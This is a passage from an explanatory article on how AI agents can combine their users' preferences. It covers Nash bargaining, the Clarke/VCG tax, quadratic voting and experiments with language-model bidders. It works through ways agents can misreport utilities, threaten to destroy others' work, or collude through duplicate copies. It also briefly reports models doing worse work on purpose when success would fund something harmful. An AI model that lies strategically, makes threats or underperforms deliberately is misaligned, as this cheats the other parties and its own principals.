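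In a small group, however, one ballot can make the shared forecast wrong. Suppose the family agrees that C has almost no chance of winning, so it gives C a weight of 1% and splits the rest equally between A and B. If everyone is honest, A wins. But a score for C now adds very little to an agent's variance, so agent 2 can report (0, 0, 1), which becomes a score of 9.95 for C. C then wins with 2.78 to A's 1.83.

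Demski also reports a strong warning from Jameson Quinn, an expert on voting methods. Quinn told him that voters' beliefs about election outcomes differ widely, and that the strategic voting this method encourages is particularly bad. Demski did not follow all of the reasoning, but came away thinking that range normalization was probably better in practice.

This example shows one way Quinn could be right. Three agents value X, Y and Z at 10, 0 and 9, and two value them at 0, 10 and 9. Everyone expects a close race between X and Y.

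- With equal variances, a strategic agent spends its whole budget on that race and leaves Z near zero. X wins, though Z has by far the highest total utility.
- On a fixed scale, a strategic agent gives its favorite 10, the rival 0 and Z 10, because supporting Z costs nothing in the main race. Z wins.

Z would win under either rule if the agents reported honestly. Variance normalization is therefore safer when a program calculates the utilities, as in Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, than when the agents report their own.

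### Multiplying the gains

John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that makes it unnecessary to choose a unit for each agent. It was meant for bargaining, where every party can refuse a deal. Let *dᵢ* be agent *i*'s utility if the group fails to agree. These values together form the disagreement point. Among the options that leave no agent below its *dᵢ*, the rule picks the one with the highest product of gains:

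(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) · (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂) · … · (*uₙ*(*x*) − *dₙ*).

If agent 2 multiplies all its numbers by 1,000, every product grows by the same factor and the order stays the same. If it adds 100 to all of them, the addition cancels out in the subtraction. Taking each agent's worst itinerary as its disagreement point, the family gets 10 · 0 · 10 = 0 for A, 7 · 8 · 4 = 224 for B and 0 · 10 · 0 = 0 for C. B wins, whatever unit each agent uses. (Ecoffet and Lehman also test something called Nash voting, but that is a game in which parties spend a budget of votes.)

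Nash allowed lotteries between agreements and proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the units don't matter, no other agreement is better for one party without being worse for another, parties in identical positions get equal treatment, and removing an agreement that would not have been chosen doesn't change the choice. With lotteries, the family would choose a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of A, which has a product of 257. Nash's rule ranks this lottery above both A and B, which a weighted sum of utilities never does, so a group that follows Nash's rule gives up Harsanyi's premise that the group obeys expected utility theory.

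Multiplying utilities works well when there is something to divide. Demski imagines two people who must split a dollar or lose it. If one gets *x* and the other gets 1 − *x*, the product *x*(1 − *x*) is highest when each gets 50 cents, however strongly either claims to want the money. If the group instead normalizes their utilities and adds them, every split has the same total, so adding doesn't favor an equal one.

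An option's product is zero if even one agent gains nothing from it, no matter how much the others like it. When the disagreement point is each agent's worst option, any agent can therefore veto an option by ranking it last. In a large group, every option may be somebody's worst, and then all the products are zero. Agent 3 could cause this in the family by falsely ranking B last. The tie-breaking rule would then pick the itinerary, unless lotteries are allowed.

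### Threats and the disagreement point

The disagreement point can decide the outcome. Suppose agents 1 and 3 can cancel a booking that agent 2's relative has already paid for, which would leave agent 2 ten units worse off than under A. If they threaten to cancel it unless the family agrees, agent 2's gains become 10 from A and 18 from B. The products are now 1,000 for A and 504 for B, so A wins. A would also win if the threatened loss were just over three units.

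In Demski's version, one of the people splitting the dollar can destroy $20 of the other's money at no cost. Nash's rule gives the whole dollar to the person making the threat, because the victim already gains $20 from any agreement. A threat to destroy a single dollar would have the same effect. Among coding agents, the rule would reward an agent that has permission to delete the others' work and is willing to do so.

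Using the worst listed option as the disagreement point allows similar manipulation. Agents 1 and 3 could propose a fourth itinerary that agent 2 values at −10 and that they value at least as much as C. The products for A and B would again be 1,000 and 504. Nash's condition about removing unchosen agreements holds only while the disagreement point stays fixed.

A group can rule out threats by using what would happen without any bargaining as the disagreement point. This could be a random dictatorship, with each agent equally likely to be picked. But no itinerary improves on this for all three agents, so a family that can't use lotteries has nothing to choose from. If lotteries are allowed, the best one gives A a 52% chance and B a 48% chance. A's chance was only 30% when the worst itineraries were the disagreement point.

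The agents may also lie about the disagreement point. If one of the people splitting the dollar convincingly claims that walking away is worth 20 cents to them, the rule gives them 60 cents. This problem remains even if everyone can observe the disagreement outcome, because only the agent can report its utility for that outcome.

### Lying about the shape of utility

Under Nash's rule, an agent gains nothing by inflating every number by the same factor, but it can still gain by distorting the spacing between them. Suppose two agents are splitting a dollar. The first agent's utility is the square root of its share, *x*, so the first few cents matter most to it, while the second agent's utility is proportional to its share. The product √*x* · (1 − *x*) is highest at *x* = 1/3, so the first agent, which is more cautious, gets only 33 cents. If it falsely reports that its utility is also proportional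 to its share, it gets 50 cents.

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analyzes such reports for two parties dividing a single good. Everyone knows that both want more of the good, and each party may report any utility function that shows caution or neutrality toward risk. Each party then does best by reporting the least cautious function allowed, whatever the other does. If both may report utility proportional to the amount they receive, they do so and split the good equally. This result of lying is fairly harmless, but an honest agent with a cautious user would get less for that user than a dishonest one would.

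The family's choice has no such limit on reports. Suppose it allows lotteries and uses the worst itineraries as the disagreement point. Agent 3 could report that B is worth 0 instead of 4, which makes it look less willing to accept B in place of a gamble on A. This false report raises the chance of A from 30% to 54% and agent 3's true expected utility from 5.8 to 7.3.

However, Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, show that caution can help a party when the agreements themselves are gambles. A cautious party needs better terms before it will accept a deal that might leave it worse off than no deal. An agent would therefore have to know which type of bargain it faced before it knew whether to overstate or understate its caution.

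When several goods are being divided, an agent can also lie about which ones it wants. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that for a class of bargaining rules, one possible result of both parties lying is the division a market would produce if they started with equal budgets.

Utilities can also be distorted by accident. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) notes that this may happen when developers estimate utilities from comparisons, as they do when training language models on human feedback. The estimates may rank outcomes correctly but get the spacing wrong, which changes the result of Nash's rule. The paper proposes a mediator that asks each agent only in which direction it would like to change a proposal. The answers don't depend on the spacing, but the paper proves that no mediator using only such answers can always find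 Nash's solution.

Restricting reports to yes or no doesn't make the rule strategy-proof either. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives an example in which every utility is 0 or 1 and one agent raises its expected utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by lying.

For dividing a budget, there is at least a limit on how much a voter can gain by lying. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, consider voters who approve some projects and want as much money as possible to go to those projects. By an earlier theorem, no strategy-proof rule can both avoid waste and guarantee every voter something. Nash's rule does both, and Aziz and colleagues prove that a lie can at most double a voter's utility under it. No rule that meets the same main standard of fairness to groups has a lower limit.

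Suppose four agents divide computing time among projects *a*, *b* and *c*. Agent 1 approves *a* and *b*, agent 2 only *a*, agent 3 *b* and *c*, and agent 4 only *c*. If all are honest, splitting the time equally between *a* and *c* maximizes the product, and agent 1 gets 50% of the time for projects it likes. If agent 1 hides its approval of *a*, the rule gives 25% to *a* and 37.5% each to *b* and *c*, so agent 1 gets 62.5%. Agent 1 gains because agent 2's vote still secures some time for *a*, while its own vote now supports only *b*.

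In Aziz and colleagues' simulations, almost every election under Nash's rule had a voter who could gain by lying, but the gains were never large. Almost every election under the egalitarian rule, which does as much as possible for the worst-off voter, also had such a voter, and the gains were considerably larger.

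## The Clarke tax among automated agents

Under the rules described so far, an agent that changes the group's choice pays nothing for the others' losses. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed charging it for them. Each agent states an amount of money for every option, and the option with the highest total wins. An agent whose report changed the winner then pays a tax equal to the loss it caused the others. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem covers only rules without payments, so it does not rule out that this one is strategy-proof.

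Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991), in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, proposed that software agents use the tax to agree on a joint plan. Agents at the time usually negotiated. Ephrati and Rosenschein argued that negotiation served mainly to reveal each agent's preferences, so a tax that revealed them directly would make much of the negotiation unnecessary.

They contrasted the tax with sealed bidding, in which the option with the highest total also wins but agents pay what they bid. An agent that expects its favorite to win anyway bids less to save money, and if several agents do this, the favorite can lose. Under Clarke's rule, an agent's payment depends on the other agents' bids, so a lower bid saves nothing unless it changes the winner.

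### The family pays

Suppose the numbers in the family's table are amounts of money that each relative would really pay, in units of €10. A wins with 20 units, against 19 for B and 10 for C. To find the taxes, remove one agent at a time and add up the other two agents' amounts:

| | A | B | C | Winner | Tax on the missing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without agent 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | B | 12 − 10 = 2 |
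| Without agent 2 | 20 | 11 | 0 | A | 0 |
| Without agent 3 | 10 | 15 | 10 | B | 15 − 10 = 5 |

Agents 1 and 3 are both pivotal, so both pay the tax. Agent 2 did not change the outcome, so it pays nothing, but it also gets no compensation for ending up with its worst itinerary.

Under the Clarke tax, the lies that worked under other rules leave agent 2 worse off. If it raises its amount for B from 8 to 10, B wins by 21 to 20. Agent 2 gains 8 units, but the others' total falls from 20 to 11, so agent 2 pays a tax of 9. Multiplying all its numbers by 1.5 also makes B win, with the same gain and tax. Multiplying them by 6 makes C win, which is worth 10 to agent 2, but the tax is 20.

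Payment fixes the unit. When agents only added up utilities, (0, 8, 10) and (0, 12, 15) described the same preferences. Under the tax, reporting 12 is an offer to pay up to 12. If agent 2's user would pay that much, B should win, and the user gains 3 units after the tax.

Options that nobody wants, such as staying at home, also lose their influence. Amounts of money have no fixed maximum or minimum, so agent 1 can state a large negative amount for staying at home without changing its other amounts.

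### Why honesty is the best policy

Write *vᵢ*(*x*) for the amount agent *i* reports for option *x*, and *x*\* for the option with the highest total. The VCG mechanism, named after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges agent *i*

*tᵢ* = max over *x* of Σ *vⱼ*(*x*) − Σ *vⱼ*(*x*\*), where both sums run over all agents *j* except *i*.

The proof assumes quasi-linear utility: an agent's final utility is the true value of the outcome to it, *uᵢ*(*x*\*), minus its payment. Substituting the formula for the tax gives

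*uᵢ*(*x*\*) − *tᵢ* = [*uᵢ*(*x*\*) + Σ *vⱼ*(*x*\*)] − max over *x* of Σ *vⱼ*(*x*).

Agent *i* cannot affect the last term, which contains only the others' reports. It can affect the bracket only by changing which option wins. The mechanism picks the option that maximizes *vᵢ*(*x*) + Σ *vⱼ*(*x*). If agent *i* reports its true values, that option also maximizes the bracket, so no other report can do better. This holds whatever the other agents report, even if they lie, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

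Theodore Groves showed that the last term can be any amount that agent *i*'s own report doesn't affect. Clarke's choice ensures that an honest agent never ends up worse off than if it had abstained. Let *y* be the option that would win without agent *i*. The bracket is at least as large for *x*\* as for *y*, so the agent's final utility is at least *uᵢ*(*y*). Agent 3, for example, ends up with 10 − 5 = 5. If it had abstained, B would have won, which is worth 4 to it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies the rule to agents that report costs and uses the term "individual rationality" for the related condition that a truthful agent never ends up with negative utility.

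The best-known special case of the Clarke tax is William Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins an item and pays the second-highest bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) checks case by case that bidders do best by bidding honestly. If an item is worth 10 to you and the highest rival bid is 7, an honest bid wins and you gain 3. Bidding 12 gives the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item. If the item is worth only 5 to you, an honest bid loses the auction, while a bid of 8 wins but makes you pay 7, a loss of 2.

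### Putting a value on a state of the world

An honest agent still has to know what an outcome is worth to it. Ephrati and Rosenschein illustrated the difficulty with a blocks world, a standard test problem in early AI. Three agents share a table with four places and blue, green, red and white blocks. Agent 1 wants green in place 3 and white in place 2. Agent 2 wants red on white and white on green. Agent 3 wants white in place 3 with blue on top. Every move costs 1, and each agent values its goal at the number of moves it would need to get there alone, which is 2, 3 and 4. The agents vote on six possible arrangements, and the paper gives three ways to set their amounts:

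- An agent can give its full value to arrangements that achieve its whole goal and zero to all others. Agent 3 then gets its way and pays a tax of 3. Compromises have no chance, because half a goal counts for nothing.
- It can give credit for each part of the goal that an arrangement achieves. The same arrangement wins, with a tax of 1.5. But partial credit can mislead. One arrangement already has red on white, which earns half of agent 2's value, though agent 2 would have to take red off again to get white onto green.
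- It can subtract the cost of reaching its goal from there. An arrangement that puts agent 3 five moves away from its goal, instead of the original four, is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to it.

With future costs, the winning arrangement is one move away from each agent's goal. It is worth 1, 2 and 3 to the agents, a total of 6, and nobody pays a tax. The agents are honest under all three methods, but the winner and the taxes differ. The proof shows that agents should report their values truthfully, but not how to calculate them.

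The agents also need a list of alternatives to vote on. Ephrati and Rosenschein have a program build it from the agents' declared goals, by listing every maximal set of conditions that can be true together. They argue that agents then have no reason to declare false goals. If the program also picked the best alternative itself, an agent could make its favorite win by adding conditions to its declared goal that the favorite already meets.

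### The money has to leave the group

The family's taxes add up to 7 units, but A is worth only 1 unit more to them than B. If the tax money disappears, the relatives are left with a combined 13 units, whereas B without any tax would have given them 19.

Sharing the tax revenue among the agents would remove their incentive to report honestly. If each agent gets a third of the total tax, agent 2 can gain by reporting 8.9 for B instead of 8. A still wins, but the taxes on agents 1 and 3 rise to 2.9 and 5.9, and agent 2's share grows from 2.33 to 2.93. Ephrati and Rosenschein found a similar lie in the blocks world, where agent 1 could raise the total tax from 0 to 4 by understating its value for the compromise.

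Their remedy was to divide the agents into voting groups and pay each group's taxes to agents outside it. Agents whose goals involve the same objects would vote together. An agent could pay its debt later by working towards an outsider's goal, which would remove the need for a common currency but require careful bookkeeping. They noted that the total tax generally shrinks in larger groups, because a single agent is less likely to change the outcome.

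Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the 1970s that the problem has no complete solution. If agents may have any valuations, a strategy-proof rule that always picks the highest total must use payments of the kind Groves described, and no such payments always add up to zero. Two agents voting on a project are enough to see why. The project goes ahead if their values *v*₁ and *v*₂ have a positive sum. Agent 1 pays some amount *h*₁(*v*₂), minus *v*₂ if the project goes ahead, and agent 2 pays *h*₂(*v*₁), minus *v*₁ if it does. For the payments to cancel out, *h*₁(*v*₂) + *h*₂(*v*₁) must equal *v*₁ + *v*₂ when the project goes ahead and 0 when it doesn't. If each value can be 1 or −1, this requires

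*h*₁(1) + *h*₂(1) = 2 and *h*₁(−1) + *h*₂(−1) = 0,

*h*₁(1) + *h*₂(−1) = 0 and *h*₁(−1) + *h*₂(1) = 0.

Both lines contain the same four terms, but the upper line adds up to 2 and the lower line to 0, so no choice of *h*₁ and *h*₂ can satisfy both.

A group can keep its money if it sometimes accepts a worse choice. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Boi Faltings suggested leaving one agent out of the vote and giving it the taxes the others pay. If the family picks the excluded agent at random, B wins when agent 1 or 3 is left out, and A wins when agent 2 is left out. The average total is 19.3 units, and none of it is lost. For a small group, this seems clearly better than the original tax.

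Dividing the work causes a separate problem. If agents contribute to a plan in proportion to the value they state for it, they have a reason to understate that value. Ephrati and Rosenschein considered instead basing each agent's share on how well the plan fits its declared goal. But an agent could then declare a goal quite unlike the plan it expects to win, do little of the work, and still vote for what it really wants. Equal shares, or any others fixed in advance, avoid both problems.

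### Coalitions and copies

The proof covers only one agent lying alone. Ephrati and Rosenschein warned that coalitions could manipulate the tax and left the problem for later work. In the family, agents 1 and 3 can agree to each add 10 units to the amount they report for A. A would then still win if either one of them were removed, so neither is pivotal and both taxes fall to zero.

This lie only saves money, but other lies can change the winner. Suppose agent 2's user enters a second copy of the agent, and both copies report 30 for C and nothing for the rest. C, the itinerary that both other relatives like least, wins with 60 units against 20 for A. If either copy were missing, C would still win by 30 to 20, so neither copy pays anything. A single agent reporting 30 would have paid 20.

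People can collude too, but they have to find partners they trust. A user can start a second agent in seconds and rely on it to cooperate with the first. A voting system for AI agents therefore needs to identify each agent's principal and should allow only one report per principal.

### What the reports give away

An honest agent must disclose what its user would pay for every option, including those that could not have won. Agents can also infer others' preferences from the taxes. From its tax of 2, agent 1 can work out that the other two together preferred some other itinerary to A by exactly 2 units.

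The preferences an agent reports can later be used against its user. A hotel on itinerary A that learns how much agent 3's user prefers A to B can raise its price, and an agent that expects this has a reason to understate the preference. Whoever runs the vote could also cheat, just as a seller who sees a bid of 90 in a second-price auction could invent a rival bid of 89 to make the bidder pay 89.

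*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes a message format for auctions that deals with part of this. Bids go only to the auctioneer until bidding closes, which hides them from other bidders but not from the auctioneer. Each bid comes with a coded fingerprint so that the bidder can't change the number afterwards.

### What an AI agent loses when it pays

Quasi-linear utility means that one unit of tax hurts an agent as much as one unit of value helps it. This is a reasonable approximation for people spending small sums of their own money. A language model has no money of its own, so the designer has to decide what it gives up when taxed.

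The simplest option is for the agent to pay the tax with its principal's money. The principal's preferences then count, and those of rich principals count for more. The agent must also treat spending that money as a real loss. An agent given a credit card and told only to get the best trip would pay 9 units for an itinerary worth 8. Spending limits cause trouble even for a loyal agent. If agent 3's user has only 4 units to spend, an honest report leaves a debt of 5.

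Agents could instead pay in computing credits. *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a broker that matches many requests to language-model agents run by different operators. The broker maximizes the value of the matches minus their cost, then charges each request the cost of serving it plus the loss it causes to others. The cost depends on the number of tokens (pieces of text) processed, with a separate price for text the agent already holds in memory. In simulations, the system cut the average cost of service by 35%. Liu and colleagues assume that operators report costs honestly, since the broker can measure them, and acknowledge that the payments won't generally balance. They also note that the honesty guarantee depends on finding the exact maximum, which is trivial with three itineraries but can be hard when the options are combinations of many choices.

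Credits discourage exaggeration only if the agent could otherwise use them for something of steady value. If the credits expire tonight, the agent loses nothing by spending them. Whoever hands out the credits also decides how much each agent's preferences count.

A third possibility is to subtract the tax from an agent's reward in training. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* connects VCG payments to the difference reward, a method for training teams of agents. Each agent's reward is the team's result minus a baseline that the agent's behavior doesn't affect, just as the last term of the VCG formula doesn't depend on the agent's report. Such training could plausibly teach agents to report honestly. But the developer would have to specify the values that the agents are rewarded for, so the developer's preferences would be the ones that count.

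A designer can't assume that an already trained model will avoid a tax just because the prompt mentions one. The models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did not work harder for outcomes they preferred, although they did produce worse work when success would fund something harmful. Telling the model to maximize profit does seem to work, and the auction experiments below rely on that instruction or a similar one.

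### Language models in second-price auctions

Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 auctions with each of two models from Meta. Three agents bid for one item, with private values such as 40, 65 and 90. The agent with the highest value should win and pay 65. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, it bid 90 in one trial and between 75 and 100 in the other 29. The agent with the highest value won every auction with both models.

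The two researchers conclude that a rule that guarantees honesty doesn't necessarily make language models behave honestly, and that checking outcomes alone would miss the difference. Both points are fair, but the small model's errors were also harmless. If the other two agents bid their values, any bid above 65 wins at the same price. A bid of 75 therefore changes neither the outcome nor the price, so these bids look like imprecision rather than an attempt to gain.

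Imprecision would matter more in a close vote. The small model's bids had a standard deviation of about 6% of the true value. If every number in the family's table had independent, normally distributed errors of that relative size, B would beat A about 18% of the time.

Larger comparisons show that results depend heavily on the model. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave models private values, told them to maximize expected profit, and compared their bids with estimates from published experiments on people. The table gives the average gap between bid and true value in second-price auctions, as a percentage of the average value.

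| Bidder | Average error |
|---|---|
| People | 5.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% |

People mostly bid too much in these auctions, while most of the models that erred bid too little. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, looked for the reason in the short plans the models wrote before bidding. The older models often planned to keep a profit margin by bidding slightly below their value, which is sensible when winners pay their own bid but a mistake when they pay the second-highest. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid.

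Changing the auction format reduced bidding errors. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises step by step and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. Gemma 3 27B's sealed bids, on values from $0 to $49, averaged $5.30 too low, but its bids in the clock auction averaged only $0.30 too low. Listing a bid's possible outcomes in the prompt cut the older models' average error from $3.20 to $1.29.

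More capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, had an average error of only $0.03. But when Zhu and colleagues described the same rule in terms of a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had correctly derived the best strategy for a different kind of auction, in which winners pay their own bid. GPT-5 was unaffected. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* reports that strategy-proof rules work better with language models than with people. Together, these results are encouraging for capable models given a clearly worded rule.

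Each auction sold a single item whose value the experimenters supplied. In the 1991 proposal, an agent has to state an amount for every option, and if it serves a user, it must first estimate those amounts.

### Does VCG fail when the prompt changes the valuation?

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims to prove that VCG fails for language models. The same model can prefer option *a* under one prompt and option *b* under another. When this happens, Guo argues, some assignment of prompts always lets an agent gain by reporting the valuation it would have had under a different prompt.

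The proof reverses the sign of the Clarke tax, so its formula pays an agent for making the others worse off. In the family, agent 2 would collect 9 units for forcing B on the others, which would make exaggeration profitable. With the correct sign, the proposed lie never helps. Switching the winner from *a* to *b* would benefit the agent only if the others gained more from the switch than the agent lost. But then *b* would have had the higher total, and an honest report would already have elected it.

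The theorem about VCG therefore holds regardless of where an agent's valuation came from. But it assumes that each agent has one fixed valuation to report, and that assumption can fail. How serious this is depends on why the prompt changed the reported numbers.

A model should report different values for two users who give it different instructions, because each report describes a different principal. It should not report different values when the wording changes in an irrelevant way and the user's wishes stay the same. Suppose such a change leads agent 2 to report (0, 12, 15) for a user whose true values are (0, 8, 10). B wins, and the user pays a tax of 9 for a gain of 8. Honest reporting would still have been best for the user, but the agent failed to report the true values. If the valuation changes between the vote and the trip, it may be unclear which report would have been honest.

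Guo also describes a compliance assistant that serves a company, its regulators and its auditors, and suggests that the company could choose prompts that suit its own interests. This danger is real, but it is more like tampering with another voter's ballot than misreporting one's own preferences. No tax on the affected agent would prevent it, so the group needs to control who can write into each agent's prompt.

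Guo adds that the failure may not be common, since it requires a particular assignment of prompts. In tests on 500 game situations, prompts reversed a preference at an estimated rate of 1.5% to 3.1% in four older models, including GPT-4. The thesis recommends rules under which an agent can see at each step that the honest move is safe. The ascending clock is such a rule, and it helped the models that Zhu and colleagues tested. It makes honest bidding easier, but the agent still needs to have a valuation.

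### How stable the stated amounts are

A single utility function predicts most of a language model's choices between outcomes, but VCG also requires the amounts the model reports to be consistent.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. They asked how much the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another.

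The two kinds of answer should agree. Suppose a model says that the user would pay up to $300 for one flight and $220 for another, and both cost $200. The second flight would have to be $80 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model says $40 when asked directly, no single set of values fits its answers. Ford and colleagues let each item have any value and assumed only that utility is quasi-linear, meaning the item's value minus its price, as VCG also requires. They found large inconsistencies in all three domains, particularly between the two kinds of question.

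Asking again doesn't solve this, because the disagreement remained when repeated answers were averaged. The test also doesn't show which answer is closer to what the user wants, if either is. In the family's vote, agent 2 might value B at 8 when asked about each itinerary separately, but at 10 when asked what price difference would make its user indifferent between A and B. B wins only if the agent reports 10. The user then pays 9 units for something worth either 8 or 10, and nobody can tell whether the user has gained. The group should at least ask every agent the same question, and an agent facing a large tax should check the amount with its user before it reports.

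## Quadratic voting

Under the Clarke tax, an agent acting alone does best by reporting honestly, but two agents acting together can defeat the tax, and the money it raises has to leave the group. Quadratic voting has simpler prices, but it makes agents only approximately honest. Each agent buys as many votes as it likes, including fractions of a vote, and *v* votes cost *v*², so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The option with more votes wins. The economist Glen Weyl proposed the rule in this form in 2012, though economists had suggested quadratic prices for public goods since the 1970s.

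In the basic version, voters choose between two options. C has no chance in the family's vote, so suppose the family chooses between A and B. All amounts are again in money. Agent 1 prefers A by 3 units, agent 2 prefers B by 8, and agent 3 prefers A by 6.

### Why the price is quadratic

Suppose an agent has a stake of *u* and expects each vote it buys to raise its favorite's chance of winning by a fixed amount *p*. If it buys *v* votes, its expected gain after paying is

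*p·u·v* − *v*².

When an agent holds *v* votes, buying slightly more costs 2*v* per vote and adds *p·u* per vote to its expected gain. It should therefore keep buying until 2*v* = *p·u*, so *v* = *p·u*/2. If *p* is the same for everyone, each agent's votes are proportional to its stake, and the side with more at stake wins.

With *p* = 0.2, the three agents buy 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6 votes. A wins by 0.9 to 0.8, as it should, because its supporters have 9 units at stake and B's supporter has 8. The agents pay 0.09, 0.64 and 0.36. The group can split each payment equally among the other agents without changing anyone's incentives, because no agent's refund depends on its own purchase. The family then keeps all its money, whereas the Clarke tax took 7 units from it.

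Other prices don't produce votes proportional to stakes. If every vote costs the same amount *c*, the expected gain is (*p·u* − *c*)·*v*, so an agent buys either no votes or as many as it can afford. At a price of 1.5 per vote, only agent 2 would buy any, since its *p·u* is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If *v* votes cost *v*³, an agent stops when 3*v*² = *p·u*, so its votes are proportional to the square root of its stake. The table shows the relative size of the two sides' votes at three prices, for the family and for a second group in which agent 3's stake is only 3.

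| Price of *v* votes | Votes proportional to | Stakes 3, 8, 6 | Stakes 3, 8, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*^1.5 | *u*² | B wins, 64 to 45 | B wins, 64 to 18 |
| *v*² | *u* | A wins, 9 to 8 | B wins, 8 to 6 |
| *v*³ | √*u* | A wins, 4.2 to 2.8 | A wins, 3.5 to 2.8 |

Only the quadratic price picks the option with more at stake in both groups. Lalley and Weyl (2015), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove more generally that if *p* is the same for everyone, no other price always gives the right result. If doubling an agent's stake more than doubles its votes, a few agents with large stakes can beat a crowd whose total stake is slightly larger. If it less than doubles them, the crowd can win even when its total stake is smaller. As the price gets close to linear, the agent with the largest stake decides everything, and as it gets steeper, the rule approaches one agent, one vote.

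### When an agent can see that it is pivotal

The derivation assumes that *p* stays the same however many votes an agent buys, which can be badly wrong in a group of three. Suppose agent 2 finds out that the other two together hold 0.9 votes. If it buys 0.95 votes instead of 0.8, it pays 0.95² − 0.8² = 0.26 more and wins an outcome worth 8 to it. The group then gets B, the option with the lower total.

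Agent 3 could respond by raising its purchase to 0.7 votes for an extra 0.13, and agent 2 would then want to buy more again. If all the agents know each other's stakes, no set of purchases is stable. The losing side would save money by buying no votes, the winners would then need hardly any, and the losers could outvote them at almost no cost.

One remedy is to pick the winner by a lottery in which each option's chance rises smoothly with its vote total. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) analyzes such a system, the Quadratic Transfers Mechanism, in which agents buy votes on each option at quadratic prices. It also handles more than two options. In a simple two-option version, an option with *n* votes has a chance proportional to *e*ⁿ, so near a tie each extra vote raises an option's chance by about 25 percentage points. The family's agents buy about 0.37, 1.00 and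 0.75 votes, and none of them can gain by changing its purchase. The drawback is that A wins only 53% of the time.

### The large-population theorem

In a large group, no agent can know the others' votes precisely, so the original argument comes closer to the truth. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, prove a theorem about this case. Its conditions are fairly strict:

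- Every voter's value comes independently from the same smooth distribution, which has an upper and a lower limit and leaves no gaps between them.
- Voters know this distribution and their own value, but not the other voters' values.
- Voters care about money and outcomes in the same unit and maximize their expected gain.
- A nearly tied vote leads to a result between the two options instead of a sudden switch.

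In an equilibrium, no voter gains by changing only their own purchase of votes. The theorem covers equilibria in which voters with equal values buy equal numbers of votes. In every such equilibrium, expected inefficiency approaches zero as the number of voters *N* grows. Expected inefficiency is 0 if the group always picks the option with more total value and 1 if it never does. When the average voter favors one option and the outcome switches sharply enough near a tie, inefficiency falls in proportion to 1/*N*. The two researchers conjecture the same rate when the average value is exactly zero.

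The proof shows that if A is the clear favorite, its supporters have little reason to buy votes, but if they buy hardly any, a single determined opponent can buy the election. Suppose the largest possible stake on B's side is 8. A voter with that stake would pay up to 8 to turn a certain defeat into a win, and 8 units buy 2.83 votes. A's lead therefore settles at around 2.83 votes, however large the group is. Many opponents would try to buy the election if the lead were smaller, and A's supporters would stop buying votes if it were much larger, because no opponent could then buy the election and the chance of a close vote would vanish. In a group of 1,000, a typical supporter buys about 0.003 votes. The probability that a group of *N* voters includes an opponent extreme enough to overturn the result is of order 1/*N*, and this small risk gives everyone else a reason to buy votes.

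Most estimates of the actual losses are low. Weyl worked out an example based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, adjusted so that the average value was zero. Lalley and Weyl report that inefficiency in this example was about 4.5% with 101 voters and 0.0045% with 100,001. The formula is of little use for groups of fewer than about 50, but Weyl also solved examples with small numbers of voters by computer and found none with inefficiency above 4%. This suggests that the family's trouble comes less from its size than from agent 2 knowing how the others will vote, so sealed purchases would help.

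Quadratic voting is less efficient when a few voters have enormous stakes. If voters' values are distributed roughly like US incomes, inefficiency falls only as 1/√*N* and can still be several percent with many thousands of voters.

Voters must also have similar beliefs about *p*. If only agent 2 thinks that *p* is 0.3, it buys 1.2 votes and B wins, just as if it had exaggerated its stake. Weyl (2015), in *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, points out that such errors can be systematic. Supporters of the expected loser tend to think the race is closer than others do, so they buy too many votes. In his examples, this never caused more than 5% inefficiency. He says his calculations are not full proofs, and he is at least 90% confident in the results he labels "claims" and about 75% confident in his "conjectures".

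### Money or equal credits

Like the Clarke tax, selling votes for money assumes that a euro matters equally to every principal. If agent 2's user would pay six times as much for everything because they are wealthier, agent 2 buys six times as many votes, and B wins.

The alternative is to give everyone the same number of credits, which are worth nothing outside the vote. Lalley and Weyl (2018) call them "voice credits" in a later paper, also called *Quadratic Voting*. Credits work only if voters have several decisions to spend them on. If the family votes only on the trip, each agent has no other use for its 100 credits, so everyone buys 10 votes and the result is majority rule.

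Suppose, then, that the family also votes on dinner, and that a vote is equally likely to matter in both decisions. An agent does best by making its votes proportional to its stakes, scaled so that their squares add up to 100:

*vₖ* = 10 · *uₖ* / √(Σ *uⱼ*²), where *uₖ* is its stake in decision *k* and the sum runs over all decisions.

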